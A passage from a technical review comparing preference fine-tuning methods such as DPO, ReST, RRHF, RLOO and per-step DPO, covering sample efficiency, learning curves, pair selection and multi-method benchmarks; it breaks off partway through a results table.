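With supervised fine-tuning, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. If these trends hold exactly, using eight times as many problems cuts the error rate by only 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Using twice as many cuts it by 10% and 3%, respectively.

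### Correct answers with bad steps

Part of RFT's advantage came from training the model on its own solutions. Even with one self-written solution per problem, RFT beat training on the same number of solutions from the stronger models by more than 1%. Setlur and colleagues found that the pre-trained model already gave the self-written solutions a higher probability, and they argue that such solutions are easier to learn without memorising.

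But when the team fixed the set of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of self-written solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

The likely cause is that the program checks only the final answer. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs \$100 and has half the money. Her parents give her \$15 and her grandparents twice as much. One sampled solution reaches the correct answer, that she needs \$5 more, but includes the claim that she needs \$200 in total, a figure it never uses. The filter keeps this solution, and imitation raises the probability of the pointless step along with the rest of the solution.

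To test this explanation, the team inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions performed worse than the supervised model it was meant to improve. Per-step DPO, using wrong solutions sampled from the worse model, then raised accuracy by more than 6%.

ReST would have the same weakness when its reward model scores only whole responses. A response with one bad sentence can pass the threshold, and the loss then trains the model to copy that sentence too.

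### Finding the step that loses the problem

Per-step DPO needs to know where a wrong solution went wrong. Setlur and colleagues estimate this by restarting the model from each point in the solution. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after the first $i$ steps. The *advantage* of step $i$ is the change it makes:

$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$$

The team measured $Q$ for a best-of-five policy, which succeeds if any of five completions is correct. The example below uses invented success rates for a four-step solution.

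| Solution so far | One completion is right | At least one of five is right | Advantage with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 50% | 97% | |
| After step 1 | 55% | 98% | +1 point |
| After step 2 | 40% | 92% | −6 points |
| After step 3 | 1% | 5% | −87 points |
| After step 4 | 1% | 5% | 0 |

Step 2 makes the problem harder, but the model can usually recover, whereas after step 3 it almost never does. Using five completions makes this contrast much clearer, because a 40% chance of success per completion becomes a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, while a 1% chance becomes only 5%.

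The procedure for each problem is:

1. The supervised model generates eight wrong solutions.
2. The model completes each of them from every intermediate step, and the program checks the answers.
3. The developer cuts each wrong solution at the first step where $Q$ is lowest, which is step 3 in the example.
4. The shortened solution becomes the rejected response in a DPO pair, and a correct solution becomes the preferred one.

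A fuller version also searches correct solutions for steps with a low $Q$, such as the one about Betty's \$200, and uses the text up to each such step as a rejected response. This lowered the error rate on MATH further at every dataset size.

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on ideal pairs of this kind has the same optimal policy as the following objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ln\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})\;e^{A_i/\beta}\Big]$$

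Here $y_i$ is a whole step, not a token, and the average is over solutions from the supervised model. At $\beta=0.5$, step 3 would get a weight of 0.17 and a step with zero advantage would get a weight of 1. Every weight is positive, so this objective is a form of imitation. In theory, a policy could benefit from wrong solutions without a term that lowers their probability, as long as we know which steps it should copy less. The eightfold gain was measured with DPO, and it is unclear how much came from contrasting good and bad samples and how much from the information about steps.

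The proof also requires both responses in a pair to share their opening steps, so that the shared part cancels in the DPO loss. The pairs used in practice do not guarantee this. A correct solution from GPT-4 may begin differently from the wrong one, and then DPO also lowers the probability of the wrong solution's good opening steps.

The starting model matters too. On a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, per-step DPO worked well when it started from a supervised model that had trained briefly or stopped at its best validation loss, but it gave no improvement when it started from an overtrained one. The overtrained model had memorised the critical step on its training examples, so the restarts usually succeeded and the step no longer stood out.

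### What the eightfold gain leaves out

The gain is measured in synthetic problems, which leaves out the sampling each problem requires. If each wrong solution has five steps and each step needs five completions, eight wrong solutions require 200 completions per problem, plus the samples needed to find those solutions. RFT needed 100 samples. With the same sampling budget, RFT could have covered more problems or repeated its filtering.

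The experiment also used no human preferences. An answer checker costs almost nothing to run, and a wrong final answer is wrong no matter who judges it. A human preference is relative, so the rejected reply may still be good. The result is therefore strong evidence about what a model can learn from bad samples, but weak evidence about how many human labels DPO or ReST would need.

### Why pushing down a bad response can hurt a good one

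A short calculation helps explain why whole wrong solutions were such poor material. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which the parameters must move to raise each of them. A small training step of size $\eta$ that raises the first response with strength $c_1$ and lowers the second with strength $c_2$ changes the log-probabilities by approximately

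$$\Delta\ln\pi(y_w)=\eta\,\big(c_1\lVert g_w\rVert^2-c_2\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\ln\pi(y_l)=\eta\,\big(c_1\,g_w\!\cdot g_l-c_2\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Imitation sets $c_2$ to zero, while DPO sets the two strengths equal. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures overlap and is positive if raising the probability of one response also raises that of the other. The table assumes gradients of length 1 and strengths of 1, and gives values in units of $\eta$.

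| Overlap | Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Imitation | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | Contrastive | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.2 | Imitation | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| −0.2 | Contrastive | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |

Contrastive training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses twice as fast in both cases, but it raises the probability of the preferred response more than imitation does only when the overlap between their gradients is negative. A right and a wrong solution to the same problem usually share numbers, wording and several correct steps, so their overlap is probably high. If the rejected solution's gradient is also longer than the preferred one's, the preferred solution could become less likely.

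Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. If the overlap stays at or below zero on average, training with a negative term makes preferred responses at least as likely, and rejected ones at most as likely, as training without it.

Tajwar and colleagues' measurements on real preference data are consistent with this. Imitating only the preferred responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. They attribute the difference to the larger policy and to UltraFeedback's pairs, in which the two responses often come from models of different ability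 and so have less in common.

They also found that, in a small artificial task, contrastive training raised the likelihood of preferred responses when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many. A policy with enough capacity can fit a few pairs separately, but with many pairs, the updates interfere because they change the same parameters. Likelihood displacement is therefore a risk with larger datasets too, not only when training too long on a small one.

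### How rare the good responses are

Tajwar and colleagues compared imitation with contrastive training on tasks where they knew the true reward. In the simplest task, each response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The policies learned from a fixed set of responses, and the team varied whether the best responses were common or rare under the starting policy.

Imitating the best of several responses did worse than IPO, the contrastive method with a squared loss, in both cases. The gap between IPO and the best imitation method was smaller when good responses were common. When the team added a term that lowered the probability of rejected responses, best-of-n imitation improved substantially and closed the gap to IPO. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this is the cleanest evidence in the study that the negative term helps. In a version with only one token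 per response, imitation beat IPO when good responses were common.

The team next trained language models on preferences about length:

| Preferred responses | Under the starting model | DPO against imitation |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest | Rare | DPO clearly better |
| Those closest to the average length | Common | About equal |
| The shortest, with most responses in the data cut short | Rare | DPO clearly better |

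On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO also raised the reward more than imitation did.

The imitation arm in these language-model tests is a poor substitute for ReST because it fine-tunes on the preferred response in each pair, with no reward model and no new samples. ReST can filter much more strictly because it generates new samples and scores them with a reward model. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the better of two responses gives an average score only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, whereas keeping the best of 16 gives 1.77.

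A further test was fairer to filtering because each policy sampled new responses during training and a reward model scored them, so imitation could select from fresh samples too. When short responses were preferred, DPO on these samples learned faster than imitation and ended with a better policy. When the target was average length, all the methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues place ReST in the same family as these imitation methods because it samples from the policy, reuses the samples for several updates and never trains the policy to make a response less likely. The test is therefore one of the closest to a direct comparison of ReST and DPO with a shared reward model, although length is a much simpler goal than helpfulness.

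ReST reuses samples within each Grow step. With a fixed number of samples, using each one for two updates instead of one improved best-of-n imitation, but many more updates made it worse. Imitating old samples pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them. PPO could handle eight updates per sample, probably because it ignores samples that have become too unlike the current policy.

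### What the discarded samples are worth

Filtering throws away most of what the policy generates. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared RAFT, which imitates the best of $k$ new responses, with a method that uses all of them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average of the others and weights its gradient by the difference:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big]\nabla\ln\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

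For four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.1, RLOO's weights are +0.48, +0.28, −0.18 and −0.58. The weights add up to zero, and the worst response gets the largest in magnitude. RAFT would give the first response a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. Unlike DPO, RLOO also uses the size of the reward differences.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO consistently outperformed RAFT, DPO and PPO with Llama and Pythia models, on both dialogue from the HH dataset and Reddit summaries. They conclude that RLOO makes better use of online samples than RAFT. RLOO was also more robust than RAFT to noise and to the strength of the KL penalty.

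This comparison matters for human preferences because both methods depend on a reward model trained on preference pairs. It supports the idea that low-scoring samples contain useful information, but it does not favour DPO. RLOO sampled new responses during training, while DPO had only the labelled pairs. When Liu and colleagues applied DPO's loss to new samples, it beat RAFT by about 15 points on both summaries and dialogue.

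RAFT filters fresh samples by reward, so it is closer to ReST than imitation of preferred responses is. But RAFT has no threshold and keeps one response per prompt even if all the responses to that prompt are poor.

### What repeated filtering gains

None of these imitation arms tests ReST's complete procedure. *Beyond Human Data* comes closer with ReST-EM, its variant of ReST for problems with checkable answers. Unlike ReST, ReST-EM excludes human-written solutions from the training data and starts every round from the pre-trained model.

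In each round, Google's PaLM 2 models generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 APPS problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on both tasks, and the larger model gained slightly more than the smaller ones.

More rounds helped on MATH. The largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with as many samples as three ordinary rounds reached 40.3%. Later rounds can use problems that the first policy could not solve, which may explain the difference. But the gaps are small. In another test, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training problems rose from 2,000 to 4,000, which the team suspected was due to variation between runs.

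Repeating the filtering also led to overfitting. Accuracy on the training problems rose with each round, but test accuracy on MATH improved little after the first. On APPS, which has about a third as many problems, test accuracy fell in the second round. The number of different prompts therefore limits how many rounds of filtering are useful, however many samples each prompt gets.

On APPS, continuing from the previous round's model, as the original ReST does, gave similar results to restarting from the pre-trained model. But it did much worse on HumanEval, a programming test that was not part of the training. ReST's standard procedure may therefore reduce general ability more than its scores on the target task suggest.

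ReST-EM did not test a contrastive method, so its results can't be used to measure how much the rejected solutions would have helped. It did compare training on the model's own correct solutions with training on human-written ones. Using the same set of about 5,000 MATH problems, with one solution per problem, the model's own solutions gave better results.

### DPO in place of imitation

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) has the opposite gap, because it tests DPO without an ordinary imitation arm. One of its baselines, ReST-DPO, follows ReST-EM but replaces imitation with DPO. The policy writes 30 programs for each of 6,945 problems, and DPO trains it on pairs built from the programs' test-case scores.

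The main comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. The proposed method, ReST-GRPO, also drops prompts whose samples all score about the same and uses the opening lines of successful programs as extra starting points. The policy writes new endings from these openings and learns from both the good and bad endings.

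The table gives average scores on programming benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | ReST-DPO, rounds 1 and 2 | GRPO, rounds 1 and 2 | ReST-GRPO, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 52.3, 52.6 | 56.6, 59.0 | 60.4, 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3 | 57.9, 57.8 | 59.3, 58.6 | 61.2, 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3 | 49.5, 49.2 | 49.3, 49.7 | 51.1, 52.9 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6 | 48.7, 48.8 | 50.6, 51.2 | 50.9, 53.1 |

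ReST-DPO gained at most 2.3 points, and the second round added almost nothing. This is a small gain for about 208,000 samples per round, but it does not mean that imitation would have done better.

After the first round, GRPO's lead over ReST-DPO on Qwen3-8B came entirely from APPS, where GRPO scored 34.6% and ReST-DPO 15.2%. On HumanEval, ReST-DPO led 85.4% to 79.9%. Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the one in the original DPO experiments, so ReST-DPO may have changed the policy too little.

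Zhoubian and colleagues compared GRPO and ReST-GRPO in a more controlled way, starting both from the same Qwen3-8B model and giving each 2,000 updates. ReST-GRPO scored 20.7% on APPS and GRPO scored 18.0%. Total compute was almost equal, at 405 and 410 GPU-hours, but ReST-GRPO generated 80 million tokens and GRPO only 22 million. Filtering the prompts without adding new starting points gave 19.3%, so a ReST-style filter can help even when the policy does not imitate what passes the filter.

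### When imitation is enough

Imitation works best when the starting model already produces good responses fairly often and the filter identifies them reliably. In ReST-EM, the largest gains came on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The model had little room to improve on problems it almost always solved, and it produced few correct solutions to train on for those it rarely solved.

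If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 32 samples contain at least one correct solution 81% of the time, compared with 28% if it solves the problem in 1% of attempts. About a third of the MATH problems produced no correct solution, so the policy learned nothing directly from them. Negative examples do not fully solve this, because a DPO pair also needs a better response. Setlur and colleagues could take the better responses from GPT-4 or Gemini.

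Bad samples help most when good responses are rare, or when the filter misses faults in the responses it accepts. They are also more useful when they differ from the good sample at the point that decides the outcome.

Human preferences often fail to meet the conditions for either approach because a label only ranks one response above another. The preferred response may still be mediocre, and imitating it can teach a policy to copy mediocre text. DPO may also lower the probability of a rejected response that was useful. ReST avoids this second problem only to the extent that its threshold is reliable.

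The search for critical steps is even harder to transfer. It worked in mathematics because a program could quickly check hundreds of completions. If people had to judge 200 completions per prompt, a budget of 10,000 judgements would cover only 50 prompts. A reward model could provide the judgements instead, but it would have to score many continuations of flawed responses, which may be quite unlike the responses people labelled.

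## How quality changes with the number of pairs

Most of the comparisons so far gave each method a single amount of data, which is not enough to measure sample efficiency. Suppose two methods follow these invented learning curves, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs and $Q$ is a quality score out of 100:

$$Q_A=60-8\sqrt{\frac{1000}{n}},\qquad Q_B=70-28\sqrt{\frac{1000}{n}}$$

| Labelled pairs | Method A | Method B |
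|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 42 |
| 4,000 | 56 | 56 |
| 16,000 | 58 | 63 |
| 64,000 | 59 | 66.5 |

With 1,000 pairs, A would score 10 points higher than B. With 4,000 they would tie, and with 16,000 B would score higher. Which method needs fewer pairs also depends on the target score: A needs 1,000 pairs to reach 52 and B about 2,400, but to reach 58, A needs 16,000 and B about 5,400.

The error bounds of Nika and colleagues cross in a similar way when $\beta$ is fixed. The reward model's bound is lower on small datasets, and DPO's is lower on large ones. The curves also show that a small gap in quality can correspond to a large saving in labels where a curve is flat. For example, A needs another 48,000 pairs to go from 58 to 59.

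### Demonstrations against preference pairs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, measured learning curves for supervised fine-tuning and DPO with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on base models under 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions, and solving the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

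At each budget, demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and preference pairs for DPO made up the rest. Each demonstration or pair counted as one example, and prompts did not count toward the budget. This budget is broader than a label budget because it also covers the supervised stage.

Below about 1,000 examples, training only on demonstrations worked best. With more data, the best mixtures contained more preference pairs, often three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, a set of 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs) did as well as one of 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). Either the extra demonstrations had stopped helping, or so much supervised training left less for DPO to improve.

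The advantage of demonstrations at small budgets may not apply to a model that already follows instructions. A few hundred demonstrations can train a base model to write in the form of an answer, which a chat model already does. Every run also made two passes over its data. If the batch size stayed the same, a run on 100 examples had 1/200 as many updates as a run on 20,000, so DPO may have had too few steps at the smallest budgets to change the policy much.

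RRHF and ReST both imitate good responses, but the preferred response in a pair may be worse than a demonstration, so this result does not necessarily favour them at small budgets.

To see how prices affect the best mixture, Raghavendra and colleagues estimated what each kind of example costs. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a demonstration for the mathematics task cost \$0.0023 and a preference label \$0.0011. For human annotators, they cite earlier estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per preference label. They simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 on mathematics and instruction following. Buying demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than preference labels.

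### DPO without a supervised stage

Running DPO directly on a base model worked poorly in these experiments. Small models improved little on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. Using up to 10% of the budget for demonstrations before DPO raised performance on GSM8K by 15% to 20%. This also helped KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

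The problem seems to be mostly format. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each model and found that the base model often left out the steps that the instructions asked for and gave only an answer. Training with DPO on 10,000 examples produced some reasoning but not the required format. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the base model, helped slightly. If both responses in a training pair include steps, the loss never directly lowers the probability of the answers without steps that the base model tends to give.

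Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several preference methods, with and without a supervised stage. On GSM8K, the supervised model scored 26.8%, compared with 30.6% for DPO after supervised training and 36.0% for DPO on the base model. But their test prompts included five worked examples, which show the model how to lay out an answer, while Raghavendra and colleagues gave none. Both results therefore fit the explanation that the base model mainly lacks the format.

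Without a supervised stage, DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark, while KTO and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) did about as well as the supervised model. Like RRHF, CPO has no reference model and adds an imitation term to a loss on pairs, which is a reason to expect RRHF to cope better than DPO without a supervised stage. In its original experiments, RRHF did greatly improve the base LLaMA model. But KTO has no imitation term, so such a term cannot be the only way to avoid DPO's poor result.

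### When more pairs stop helping

Saeidi and colleagues also varied the size of the preference dataset. Starting from a Mistral model with supervised training on 200,000 conversations, they applied DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO to subsets of UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs. All four methods got their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. The team argues that most of the useful change happens during supervised fine-tuning, so a small amount of preference data is enough.

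Their experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Every run made one pass over its data in batches of eight pairs, with the same peak learning rate and $\beta=0.1$, so a run on 1,000 pairs had 125 updates, one on 10,000 had 1,250, and one on all 63,000 had about 7,900. In the SimPO comparison, one pass over a similar dataset took about 500 updates because the batches were larger. Agarwal and colleagues saw DPO's quality collapse after 2,000 steps in a different experiment, so the decline here may well come from overtraining. Training on both 10,000 and 63,000 pairs for 1,250 updates would test this.

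Extra pairs also made little difference to DPO in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025). On SysBench, a test of how well models follow system instructions, DPO satisfied 80.6% of the constraints after training on 5,000 pairs, 80.9% after 15,000 and 80.3% after 20,000. The team obtained the extra pairs by sampling more responses, apparently to the same prompts, so the experiment does not show how much pairs from new prompts would have helped.

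A very small experiment on writing sonnets also suggests that the number of prompts matters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three sets of pairs using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the characters of a text match those of a reference.

| Preference pairs | Source | Gain in chrF over the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
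| 65 | Prompts not used in supervised training | 0.28 |
| 97 | Poems already used in supervised training | 0.19 |
| 325 | 65 prompts, several rejected continuations each | 0 |

The largest set gave no improvement at any point in training. The gains are so small that their ranking could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that adding pairs on the same prompts helps. Researchers who report a learning curve should therefore state whether each increase in pairs also adds prompts.

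If DPO's curve is already flat at 10,000 pairs, a comparison on 60,000 pairs mostly measures how good each method can become with plenty of data. DPO's lead over RRHF in the SimPO experiments may reflect this high-data performance. It does not show how the two would compare with 1,000 or 3,000 labels.

### An offset for strong preferences

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, claim that changing DPO's loss helps most when pairs are scarce. Their loss requires a larger gap between the implicit rewards when the preferred response is much better than the other:

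$$-\ln\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\ln(s_w-s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the offset. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

With $\alpha=1$, the offset is negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. At the start of training, a pair with score gap $d$ has a gradient weight of $d/(1+d)$, compared with 0.5 for every pair in DPO. Scores in the team's film-review experiment range from 0 to 2. A gap of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.6 and a gap of 0.05 gives about 0.05, so nearly tied pairs have little effect on the new loss's gradient.

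The film-review experiment used GPT-2 Large and three dataset sizes. Amini and colleagues also included SLiC, which uses a hinge loss and no reference model. In the table, reward measures how positive the generated reviews were, with a maximum of 1. KL is the divergence from the supervised model. Both versions of DPO used $\beta=0.5$.

| Pairs | SLiC: reward, KL | DPO: reward, KL | DPO with an offset: reward, KL |
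|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81, 3.56 | 0.83, 4.13 | 0.87, 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85, 209 | 0.86, 32 | 0.89, 19 |

The offset raised the reward by 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03 at the three sizes. The 90% confidence intervals for the two versions of DPO do not overlap at any size, so the improvement is larger than the reported noise, but it is hardly larger with 5,000 pairs than with 10,000. The KL intervals overlap at all three sizes, so the lower divergence is less certain. In the main film-review experiment, the team repeated the sampling from each trained model with two random seeds, which does not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

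The toxicity experiment appears to support the claim better. With 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of GPT-Neo's text, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched the offset version. An extra 1,000 pairs are unlikely to improve DPO that much, so differences between training runs may explain part of the jump.

The team tested only one dataset size on summaries. At five sampling temperatures, the offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of direct comparisons. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

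On film reviews, the offset version of DPO reached a reward of 0.76 with 5,000 pairs. DPO would need about 5,900 to match it, estimated from a straight line between its results at 5,000 and 7,500 pairs, so the offset saved roughly 15% of the pairs. With 7,500 pairs, the offset version scored higher than DPO with 10,000, a saving of at least 25%. The saving grew although the gain in reward did not, because DPO's reward had begun to level off.

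The same number of pairs gives the offset version more information than DPO, because it also uses the size of each score gap. To provide those labels, human annotators would have to judge how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. The policies also moved much further from the starting model as the dataset grew. DPO's KL divergence rose about 80-fold between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs at the same $\beta$, so some of the extra reward may come from this movement rather than from learning the preferences better.

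### Choosing which pairs to label

A team can also improve its learning curve by choosing more useful pairs. Generating responses is usually cheaper than labelling them, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* proposes generating many responses to each prompt, selecting the most informative pairs before any labelling, and sending only those to annotators.

The selection rule comes from a bound on how far DPO's policy falls short of the best one. With enough data and under certain regularity conditions, the shortfall in reward minus KL penalty is at most

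$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen pairs provide about each direction in which the policy's parameters could move. $I$ measures how strongly each direction affects the policy's behaviour. The dagger denotes a generalised inverse, and the trace adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The bound is therefore large if the pairs provide little information about a direction that matters. A lower bound of the same form shows that no other training method could do much better with the same choice of pairs.

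With two independent directions, the trace is easy to calculate. Suppose the first direction has an importance of 16 and the second an importance of 1, and each pair informs only one of them. If a share $q$ of the pairs informs the first, the trace is

$$\frac{16}{q}+\frac{1}{1-q}$$

An even split of the labels gives a trace of 34. The minimum is 25, reached when 80% of the labels go to the important direction. Because the bound is proportional to the trace divided by $n$, the best split reaches the same bound as an even split with 26% fewer labels. If only 10% of the labels went to the important direction, the trace would be about 161, and the team would need more than six times as many labels as with the best split.

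For a real language model, the best pairs to label depend on the policy that training is supposed to find, so the method uses the starting model as a substitute. It represents each candidate pair by the difference between the two responses' hidden vectors, calculates a sampling weight for each pair, and draws the pairs to label according to these weights. A pair of nearly identical responses has a difference close to zero and adds little information.

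The team tested this rule against simple ways of choosing pairs:

| Experiment | Pairs chosen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated responses | Various budgets | Uniform choice, or choice weighted by the starting policy |
| Film reviews, choosing prompts | 175 from 1,000 prompts with one pair each | The first 175 pairs |
| Film reviews, choosing responses | One of 28 possible pairs for each of 175 prompts | The first two responses |
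| HH dialogue | 80,400 or 96,480 from 160,800 pairs | The first pairs in the dataset |

In the simulations, the rule did almost as well as one given the best policy in advance. Choosing responses uniformly needed more labels, and choosing them in proportion to their probability under the starting policy did worst. Ordinary data collection resembles the last method because it compares responses sampled from the starting policy.

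On film reviews, the selected pairs gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence, averaged over 30 runs when selecting prompts and 80 when selecting responses. On HH, a Pythia model trained on the selected pairs won more often against the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4.1, at all three sampling temperatures. But the baseline used the first pairs in the file, and if the file groups similar conversations together, those pairs may be less varied than a random sample. The paper reports better results at the same budget but does not estimate how many labels would be saved.

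A random sample may also be harder to beat with current models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule for online DPO that selects prompts where the policy is uncertain, then filters pairs by their reward gap. Random choice was a strong competitor at the same budget. A selection rule may have little to improve when the policy's own samples are already varied and relevant. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since they test different rules and different kinds of DPO.

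Other studies select pairs by quality rather than by how informative they are. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the quality of the preferred responses affects DPO's results more than that of the rejected ones, and that pairs with a large contrast help mostly because their preferred responses are better. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps the DPO training procedure fixed and combines selected pairs from several public datasets into UltraMix, a mixture that does better than larger individual datasets. A developer could apply the first finding with little effort by comparing the best responses available, though finding them may require a reward model.

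### Better pairs against a better loss

The gains from adding an offset and from selecting pairs can be compared only loosely. Both sets of experiments used GPT-2 Large on film reviews, but the offset experiments had at least 5,000 pairs and the pair-selection experiments had 175. They also used different sentiment classifiers, so the gains are not on the same scale.

The SLiC column roughly shows how much the choice between two standard losses matters. By the same straight-line estimate, DPO needed about 6% fewer pairs to match the reward SLiC reached with 7,500 pairs, and about 8% fewer to match SLiC at 10,000. Both differences are within the noise, since the two methods' confidence intervals overlap or touch. How the data was split between demonstrations and pairs mattered much more in the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues, where a good mixture performed as well as a poor one with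 four times as much data.

The eightfold gain in mathematics also depended on how the team built its pairs. The evidence that good data helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula for selecting pairs.

### The missing curves for ReST and RRHF

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a learning curve that compares ReST or RRHF with DPO at the same label counts. The SLiC results are the nearest substitute for RRHF, because both methods use a hinge loss without a reference model. They show no clear difference in reward between SLiC and DPO with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. But SLiC requires a margin between the responses, unlike RRHF.

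For ReST, the closest recent experiment varies the prompts instead of the number of labels. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, on a synthetic task. GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points on a selected set of prompts. Three rounds of fresh sampling and fine-tuning narrowed the gap by 3.2 points, or about 30%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the selected prompts than when trained on the full mixture, although the researchers had predicted an improvement.

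These results suggest that prompts chosen to help one method may not help another. They come from one base model and three random seeds per method, and the experiment did not include DPO or human preferences.

To measure a learning curve for all three methods, an experimenter would have to do more than train on smaller subsets of an existing dataset. For ReST, and for RRHF when it uses a reward model, the experimenter would have to retrain the reward model from scratch at each budget. Otherwise a policy with a nominal budget of 1,000 labels would still benefit from the thousands used to train the reward model. Each increase in budget would also have to add new prompts, and the experimenter would have to tune the number of updates separately so that larger datasets did not simply mean longer training.

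## Comparisons of many methods in one code base

When two papers disagree about DPO, the cause may be the loss, or just as easily the code, the starting model, the data or luck. Three studies narrow down the possible causes by each training many preference methods in a single code base. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports about 240 training runs in the OXRL framework. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline methods after tuning each one. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made more than 3,500 runs with a stated seventeen methods, though their results list eighteen.

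| | Li | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Llama 3 (3B and 8B), Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 (7B and 14B) | Gemma 2B |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Chat, summaries, mathematics | Summaries, dialogue |
| Settings | Fixed in advance | At least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates | Three settings, three values each |
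| Repeated training runs | Up to five | None reported for chat | None reported |

None of these comparisons included RRHF or the full ReST procedure. Li did not test any filtered imitation. Spangher and colleagues tested a method that imitates the best of several samples, which is close to one round of ReST. The evidence on RRHF comes from methods that share parts of its loss.

### Twenty losses and one significant difference

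Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 DPO variants, running each method five times with different random seeds. The models generated the preference pairs themselves on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
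| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
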